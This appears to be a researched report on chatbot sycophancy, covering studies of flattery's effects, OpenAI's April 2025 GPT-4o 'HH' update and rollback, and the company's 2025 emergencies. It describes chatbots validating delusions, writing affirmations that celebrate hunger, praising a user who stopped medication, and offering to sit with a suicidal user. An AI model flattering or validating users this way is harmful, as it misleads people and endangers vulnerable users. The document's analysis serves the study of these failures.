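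Newer and larger models respond better to instructions. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored eight of them separately for sycophancy and for coldness, which they define as ignoring or distorting what the user has shared, or overriding the user's choices. If a user believes the earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them over it, a model that agrees the earth is flat fails on sycophancy, and one that lectures about physics without mentioning the humiliation fails on coldness. Another language model played the users and kept pressuring the models for five messages.

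With an ordinary prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, nearly always after the first reply. Seven of the eight were cold in at most 5.5%. The team then tried a prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. On four models, it also tried a balanced prompt that combined firmness about facts with proportionate warmth.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy failures | Coldness failures |
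|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Balanced | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Balanced | 8.2% | Under 1% |

The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making any of them colder, so warmth and sycophancy are largely separable in capable models. The accuracy-first prompt still gave the lowest sycophancy scores, so a company that measured only sycophancy would have chosen it and released a chatbot that was often dismissive. However, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the balanced prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, and another language model did the scoring. They present the prompt as a reference point, not a recommended fix.

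### What sycophantic answers do to people

Tests on models show how often chatbots flatter, but not whether the flattery changes anyone's mind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top answer on Reddit explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home.

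The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read an answer that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
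|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, answer said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got endorsement with people who got criticism. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who got criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsement.

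Tone had no detectable effect on these judgments. A cold, machine-like endorsement influenced people about as much as a friendly one, so the effect came from the agreement. This is evidence against treating friendliness as the harm. It also means a company cannot fix sycophancy by making its chatbot sound more reserved.

The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The team measured intentions after a single session, not whether anyone apologized. Still, the results show that a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel can change how people see it, and that telling them the verdict came from an AI does not protect them.

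### Do ratings track users' interests?

In the same experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Records from a live chatbot support the same conclusion, with an important exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used an automated, privacy-preserving system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could weaken users' autonomy by distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

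Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Across milder and severe cases, Claude most often risked this distortion through flattering validation. Both were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships and health. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, users asked it to judge their partners, or had it write every message to someone they were dating, including the emoji and how many hours to wait before sending.

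The team then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken autonomy received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But they were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and there were signs of harm. Some of these users wrote comments such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

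Users' ratings can therefore reflect harm they have noticed, but not false beliefs they still hold. A company that combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from all these conversations would reward many risky ones and penalize only the few in which users came back to complain.

The comparison is limited because people who rate answers are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging answer. The researchers also could not see what users did next, so the conversations flagged for potential harm may have caused none. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or users' willingness to confide had changed.

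Anthropic's researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite dependence, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. This did not much change the share of answers that weakened users' autonomy. The reward model did not favor such answers as strongly as raw user ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

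### Heavy use and unhappiness

Two linked studies that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in March 2025 found that long daily use goes with worse outcomes. OpenAI surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and compared their answers with their patterns of use. MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for about a month. Those who used it longest each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

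The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Measuring loneliness at the start only partly solves this problem, because a breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both unhappier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would have to randomly assign how long participants talk and include people who don't use the chatbot.

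The month-long study randomly assigned some participants to a neutral voice and others to a more engaging, expressive one, which is close to varying warmth. OpenAI reported that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes overall. This is modest evidence in favor of a lively manner, but an expressive voice is not the same as a model trained to validate feelings, and a month is short compared with a habit that may last years.

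### The case for a warm manner

Adults choose their friends and doctors partly by manner, and there is no obvious reason they should not choose a chatbot the same way. OpenAI cites the principle of "treating adults like adults" and lets users select a friendly style or adjust the chatbot's warmth. A company that imposed a cold manner for everyone's good would also be deciding for its users, and might drive some to a less careful competitor.

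Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support. Others found the praise irritating, or feared that it fed anxiety and dependence. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence shows what some users value, but people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are self-selected, and users can feel supported without getting better.

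In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), psychologist Stephanie Johnson thought a friendly chatbot could help socially ostracized or neurodivergent people practice social skills, or track their thoughts as they might in a journal.

Coldness and excessive caution can also do harm. In the small-model study, one Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% when the researchers added emotional remarks to the questions. The model sometimes sent the user to crisis services instead of answering, which fails someone who is frightened about a symptom and wants to know what it means.

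The argument from choice is stronger for a chatbot's tone than for the truth of its answers. Someone who selects a friendly style has not agreed to be told that a bad medical idea is sound. Participants who called a flattering chatbot objective did not know what they were getting, so their preference for it is hardly informed consent. The Nature study complicates even the choice of tone, because if training for warmth makes a model less accurate with sad users, a user who turns up the warmth may accept a loss of accuracy without being told. A company could respect the choice by measuring that loss, reducing it and telling users about whatever remains.

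### Who wanted GPT-4o?

GPT-4o's usage gives a rough idea of how many people insist on a chatbot with one particular manner. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025 and brought it back within days after users protested. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on February 13, although software developers could still use it.

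The protest was loud for such a small share of users. A podcast host interviewing Altman that month said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the live chat. Some users tried to build their own copies. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Johnson expected some users to grieve as they might for a friend.

Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That may be too low, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of all users, the number would be closer to 800,000. OpenAI did not explain which users it had counted.

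Most of them also had no way to choose GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers could use the menu for selecting a model (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. That is still a small minority, but even paying users had to switch from a newer default model to an old one.

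The figure is therefore good evidence that the protesters did not speak for most users, who had moved on to GPT-5.2, but much weaker evidence that most users did not want warmth. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", some of whom preferred its warmth, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small group of subscribers had thus influenced the manner of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. When OpenAI counted the people still choosing GPT-4o, it had already changed the newer models in response to that feedback, so the 0.1% did not include anyone content with the replacement.

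## How did GPT-4o come to flatter its users?

The manner that GPT-4o's admirers wanted back came partly from "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, in which OpenAI trained on ChatGPT users' choices between side-by-side responses. Most of what outsiders know about LUPO comes from unnamed people quoted in the December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Low reposted. One of them described training a language model to match users' preferences in these comparisons, after which engineers could "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". That amounts to a reward model based on the preferences of ordinary users instead of paid experts.

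### Popular with voters, flat on tests

Before the launch, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4o heavily on these choices. They barely improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that it entered anonymously on LM Arena did far better than staff had expected. GPT-4o later topped the leaderboard with record scores.

Arena's voters make the same kind of choice as the ChatGPT users who supplied the training data. GPT-4o's success on Arena therefore showed that the training had worked and that its effect carried over to a different group, but not that the answers were more accurate. Flat scores on science tests don't prove that nothing improved, because people often use chatbots for tasks like drafting emails, where clarity and tone matter.

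Popularity came to matter more inside OpenAI. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, a product manager who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. Until then, success had meant impressing people with the researchers' demonstrations, and some colleagues asked why it would matter if anyone used the product. After GPT-4o came out, employees could follow its contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and heard about it at company meetings.

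One person who worked on the model said that training on user signals gave daily use "a 'wow' bump". No figure for the increase is public, and the signals may not explain all of it, because GPT-4o's launch also gave free users features previously limited to subscribers, such as web search and a memory for personal details (Fortune, 2024).

Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI had encountered the general danger in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when its safety and policy researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot friends. They found distraught users who said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company then, said that some of the harm from training chatbots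 to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Some of her colleagues had argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

### Did Google's calendar set the launch date?

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google was due to present its own AI products at its developer conference, Google I/O. Two lawsuits allege that the timing was deliberate, though none of their claims cited here are court findings. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that Altman moved up the deadline to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another bereaved parent, alleges that Altman overruled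 the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week.

Reporting from the time supports some of these claims. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush their tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the testing began. A member of the team that ran the tests confirmed that they took one week and called the schedule "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners".

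The article doesn't mention Google's conference, a change of date, or Altman overruling anyone. A wish to get ahead of Google could plausibly explain the one-day gap, but the public evidence for that motive consists of the dates and the plaintiffs' allegations.

The rush also explains little about the flattery. The tests in question looked for catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model could pass them all and still tell people whatever they wanted to hear. Extra weeks would have helped with sycophancy only if someone had been testing for it, and a year later OpenAI still had no such test in its launch process.

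### The candidate called HH

Between May 2024 and spring 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in a single model. The April 2025 update, which Turley oversaw, began with many candidates, each trained slightly differently to improve science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI named the winning candidate HH. In the A/B test, users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily.

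OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". The team's experienced designers talk with a model at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. They had spent years making ChatGPT less cautious and robotic, and more warm and empathetic, so a dislike of friendliness can't explain their objection.

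Accounts differ on how clearly the team named the problem. In its post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports. The employees' account is worse for the company because it means some staff had identified the fault before the release, not just sensed that something was wrong.

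OpenAI described the decision to release the update as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It chose the test results, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts' impressions.

The decision had some justification at the time, since experts can be wrong about what users need, and a company that held back every update somebody found slightly odd would release very little. But the A/B test was poor evidence about whether HH was too flattering, because it measured how much HH pleased people, which was the very quality the testers feared was excessive. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that HH was too flattering, and that a flattering model wins such a test 90% of the time, while a model that is simply better wins 80% of the time. A win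 would raise the chance that HH was too flattering to only 53%, so the result should have left the testers' worry almost unchanged.

It is not publicly known who made the final decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former US government technology officials, lists this as an open question, along with what scores an update needed for release and how HH's scores compared.

### Release and rollback

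OpenAI started releasing HH on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected people to notice little difference and made no formal announcement, though Altman posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users noticed at once, and many shared examples online, some from scenarios they had invented to see how far the chatbot would go. ChatGPT told one person that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, collected others in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. When a user complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, it praised the user's unusual self-awareness. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, it wrote them. Georgetown Law recorded another case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the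 walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it made its stopgap change to the system prompt, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring an older model, which took about 24 hours.

The outcry is compatible with the A/B test results because the two reflect different groups of users. The test averaged the clicks and habits of a small group who didn't know what had changed, while the complaints came from the most vocal users, who could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling everyone brilliant. Their anger doesn't show that the average user disliked HH, and nobody has published figures on whether usage fell that weekend. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI withdrew a model that had won on the company's own growth metrics. A company that cared only about daily visits would have had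 a reason to keep it, although ridicule and worried press coverage are commercial problems too.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI blamed the combination of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

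Changes that seem harmless individually can together make a model flatter its users. Suppose that on some prompt the existing rewards favor a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 0.08 points toward flattery. An engineer who tests each change separately will see the frank answer win by 0.12 points. If all three go into one model, the flattering answer wins by 0.04. A test can catch this only if it is run on the combined model and measures flattery.

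The changes can also reinforce each other. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly. Williams and colleagues found with simulated users that a model rewarded for pleasing people can please them more precisely when it has notes on what they like.

Employees offered simpler explanations. Those who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that the teams investigating HH had found a single cause, which was that training gave too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the design of the models, instead blamed the system prompt, which is separate from training, and said that it had unintended effects at launch. The prompt may well have contributed, but it can't be the only cause if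 OpenAI still needed to replace the model after rewriting the prompt.

OpenAI never said what the primary signal was or how much weight it had lost, and its two statements are hard to reconcile. In the first, published that same week, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a routine part of training its models. In the second, it said the April update had introduced a reward based on that data. Perhaps the company had previously used the data in another way, such as to select training examples.

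Neither statement mentions LUPO. If the Journal's sources are right about it, user approval already influenced GPT-4o, and the thumbs data increased that influence. That would help explain why complaints about GPT-4o's manner started before HH.

### The checks that OpenAI had

HH did not slip past an empty desk. The post-mortem describes a series of checks, most of which looked for something else.

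| Check before launch | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Not stated | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Yes | Among the best candidates |
| Tests for false or deceptive answers | Invented facts, deception | Rarely; they mainly tracked progress | Not published |
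| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model felt right in use | Not by itself | "Slightly off" |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Not stated | Users preferred it |
| Sycophancy test | – | Missing | – |
| Tests for mirroring and emotional reliance | Research projects only | Not yet part of the launch process | – |

OpenAI also checks for catastrophic risks and brings in people to attack its models, but mainly for its most capable ones and for risky new products.

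The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly checked whether the model refused dangerous users. Sycophancy can harm well-meaning users, because the model agrees with them too readily. A chatbot could therefore refuse every request for help with a weapon and still congratulate someone for stopping their medication.

OpenAI could easily have found a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and both that test and the questions from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study were publicly available. OpenAI had already instructed its models in its Model Spec not to be sycophantic. It had begun work on a test but had not added it to the launch process, so no launch check enforced this safety-relevant training target. The company has since promised to let such problems block a release.

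OpenAI was also poorly equipped to notice harm afterwards. The team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company could see within hours whether users were coming back, but had no comparable measure of their wellbeing.

### Which version did users get back?

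OpenAI said only that it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced" behavior. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, the update from late March 2025. DeepLearning.AI reported that it was a version from November 2024. OpenAI had also changed the model in January, between those two versions.

The case for GG is stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and report that OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The DeepLearning.AI article gives no source for its version number.

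It matters which account is right because Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. If they are right, OpenAI ended the crisis by giving hundreds of millions of people a model that its chief executive considered too flattering, and did so to protect the model's skills rather than its popularity. GG was presumably less flattering than HH, so "more balanced" may be accurate as a comparison.

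Other evidence suggests that the problem was older than HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said these emails first drew the company's attention to the new behavior. Some of them may have arrived before GG, which came out late that month.

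The Carrier complaint contains two dated messages from GPT-4o that fit the same pattern and, if OpenAI's dates are correct, did not come from HH. On April 21, three days before OpenAI began releasing HH, Alice Carrier told the chatbot that her girlfriend's mother was angry with her. It had almost no information about the quarrel, but it replied, "if she's mad that's on her". On June 1, more than a month after the rollback, Carrier wrote that she was considering ways to kill herself, and the chatbot offered to be the person who would sit with her in the darkness. She died in early July. Lawyers for Carrier's mother picked these messages to support a case, and the messages can't establish what caused Carrier's death.

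GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. OpenAI says it is unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises and how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. The cases also can't be tied to any one version of GPT-4o, which Tech Justice Law says was updated again in May, June and July. Still, the rollback could undo only what HH had added. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Georgetown Law, said that fully fixing sycophancy would take deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

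### Ordinary growth, without an emergency

No source reports that OpenAI had declared a commercial emergency when it trained HH or decided to release it. The only alarm known from that spring is the code orange about sycophancy. The pressures behind HH were routine. OpenAI had tracked usage for two years, A/B tests were standard practice across the industry, and user signals had already produced one great success in 2024.

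Georgetown Law says OpenAI was also cutting back on safety. Nearly half of its researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI had reportedly left in the months after it dissolved a leading safety team in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing, and that same month the company released another model, GPT-4.1, before publishing a safety report on it. All this suggests OpenAI was in a hurry, but the Model Behavior team still checked HH and reported the fault before the launch. HH got through because OpenAI gave the team's judgment less weight than the numbers, not because time was short.

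The plaintiffs go further and argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make people emotionally dependent. The public record shows that the company trained the model on user approval, favored versions that brought users back daily, and overrode a warning. It doesn't show that anyone intended the model to flatter users, and the quick withdrawal of HH is some evidence against such intent, at least for that version. A reward that favors agreement and a test that favors return visits would push the model toward flattery even if nobody intended it. GPT-4o had become sycophantic under normal business conditions, months before OpenAI's leaders told staff in October 2025 that competition had become urgent.

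## What did OpenAI's emergencies of 2025 change?

OpenAI's leaders declared at least three emergencies over ChatGPT in 2025. The first, a code orange in the spring, was about flattery. The next two, a code orange in October and a code red in December, were about competition. Users also revolted in August, and OpenAI changed the product within a day in response, though it declared no code.

In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen confirmed that the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted staff to focus on one topic. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, attribute earlier code reds to rivals such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but give no dates. DeepSeek's rise alarmed the American industry in January 2025, so OpenAI may have declared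 a code red while preparing that spring's GPT-4o updates, though no source connects the two.

### Spring: an alarm about flattery

The spring code orange, which the Wall Street Journal reported, followed the April update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. On April 28, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley remembered thinking. The company concluded that it had to speed up its work on sycophancy tests.

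OpenAI took a day to restore the older model, but its other changes took longer. In June Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users, and some offered to help. That month OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The flagged content may have had nothing to do with flattery, but the company acted on its own monitoring, whereas in April it had acted after many users complained angrily.

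The larger change came on August 7 with GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. An emergency can therefore move a model toward safety as well as away from it. But GPT-5 arrived more than three months after the war room, and OpenAI has not explained which rewards it changed to get the new behavior. OpenAI also had a motive besides safety. Users were mocking ChatGPT in public, so in this case the same fix served both the company's reputation and its users' interests.

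### August: the revolt over GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users revolted, partly because the new model's manner was colder and partly because the launch was botched. "I lost my friend overnight," one Reddit user wrote. VentureBeat collected reports that GPT-5 made basic mistakes in mathematics and logic, and Altman admitted that the router, which decides which version of GPT-5 answers a prompt, had failed for part of a day and made the model seem "way dumber".

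Within 24 hours OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan, and by August 12 every paying user could select it by default. Altman conceded that OpenAI had misjudged how strongly users felt about some of the older model's qualities.

OpenAI had no reason to panic about its usage figures. Days after the launch, Turley told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview for The Verge, that growth looked very positive. Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to keep an old model running. Turley answered that a great product has to serve both average users and the most demanding ones, and that chasing near-term metrics usually ruins a product. He added that usage data might not reflect how those demanding users felt.

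OpenAI gave users a more flattering model in April, when it trusted good metrics over its experts' doubts, and again in August, when it responded to complaints despite good metrics. A company can therefore drift toward seeking approval even when its metrics give it no reason to. Subscribers also have influence that a count of daily users doesn't measure, since 100,000 canceled Plus subscriptions would cost OpenAI $24 million a year.

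The return of GPT-4o is the clearest case that year of user demand outweighing a gain in safety, because it requires no guess about how OpenAI trained its models. Turley called GPT-5 "much less sycophantic", yet OpenAI made GPT-4o available again for six months to the people who missed it most. In the company's defense, they were paying customers who had asked for it, and everyone else stayed on GPT-5. But a user who has become dependent on a chatbot will also ask for it back. Turley said that when people called ChatGPT their only friend, it felt like a side effect that the company should take seriously and study.

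OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. On August 15, eight days after the launch, it made the default personality "warmer and more familiar" because users had found the first version too reserved and professional. The new version added small acknowledgments such as "Good question" or "Great start", or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", and reported no rise in sycophancy on the company's internal tests.

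That definition is too narrow because it leaves out sincere-sounding agreement with something false or unfair. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement was harmful regardless of its tone. OpenAI's tests may cover more than its definition does. The company did not disclose whether it had retrained the model or only rewritten the system prompt, and eight days would have been plenty of time to write a new prompt.

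### October: a growth target

In October Turley declared a code orange to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He also complained that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with several goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

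The 5% target was modest. ChatGPT's weekly users had risen 14%, from 700 million in August to 800 million by November, so leaders may have expected growth to slow. OpenAI could also pursue the target without changing the model's manner. That same month, for example, it brought ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, to more than 90 additional countries. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement".

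Turley's complaint about the safer model is more revealing than the number. A manager who sets a growth goal and blames weak growth on the model's manner has told engineers where to look for a fix, even if he never mentions rewards. He may also have been right. People who find a chatbot cold may leave for a rival with weaker safeguards, and then the first chatbot's caution no longer protects them.

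Yet OpenAI was adding safeguards in the same month. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model that most people used, after training it to recognize emotional distress and calm the conversation. On October 27 it added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. It gave this section the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. Staff therefore had a goal of more daily users, but a rule against gaining them through isolation or emotional reliance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how staff settled conflicts between the goal and the rule.

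Meanwhile, Altman was loosening other limits. In mid-October he posted that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Heidecke's team had examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. It also found potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, equivalent to 1.2 million people. When the company adjusts the model for everyone, a "very small percentage" of users can be hundreds of thousands of people, though these figures don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's condition.

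### GPT-5.1 becomes warmer by default

On November 12, at most six weeks after Turley's message, OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), described the Instant version as "warmer by default and more conversational", and the slower Thinking version as warmer and more empathetic. OpenAI said users wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. It also renamed its optional "Listener" style "Friendly" and added "Candid", "Quirky" and "Professional" styles.

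OpenAI printed old and new answers side by side. In one pair, a user has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people probably didn't. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered without the "probably" and added that such moments make a person more likable. Neither model had access to the colleagues' thoughts, but only GPT-5's answer was hedged. One answer to a trivial worry can't establish how GPT-5.1 usually behaved, but OpenAI chose it as an advertisement, so it does indicate what the company regarded as an improvement.

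OpenAI began the shift toward GPT-5.1's warmth before the code orange. Turley promised in August to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5, and the first update came out on August 15, at least six weeks before the alarm in October. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that the August revolt influenced both models. The code orange could have made the change larger or brought it forward, but no published account describes how it affected GPT-5.1's training.

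### December: the code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November to wide praise, and it outperformed OpenAI's best models on several tests. Kahn and colleagues report that the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. By SimilarWeb's preliminary count, visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November. November is a day shorter, which takes about 3% off a month's visits, so ChatGPT's daily traffic was roughly flat. Gemini's visits rose by 14% over the same period.

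On Monday, December 1, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025). The Journal saw the memo, and eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* (2025) relays its main aims: a better "day-to-day experience", more personalization, faster and more reliable answers, and a wider range of questions ChatGPT could handle.

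To free up staff, Altman postponed work on advertising, shopping and AI agents, and told the company to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. Several of these were supposed to bring in money, so with the code red Altman put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of OpenAI's near-term revenue. That choice makes sense only if leaders believed lost users would be hard to win back. Altman thinks of new competitors as a pandemic that a company has to fight before it spreads, according to a person who had heard about OpenAI's thinking.

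In the memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, interpret this as an order to rely more on one-click feedback from users than on professional evaluations. They write that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now enjoy the benefits. But one of the people who described the memo for *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) spoke of a "surge" to improve ChatGPT to Bloomberg, which also reported that Altman had not specified which fixes should come first. Both accounts can be right, because Altman named a kind of data without stating what engineers should do with it.

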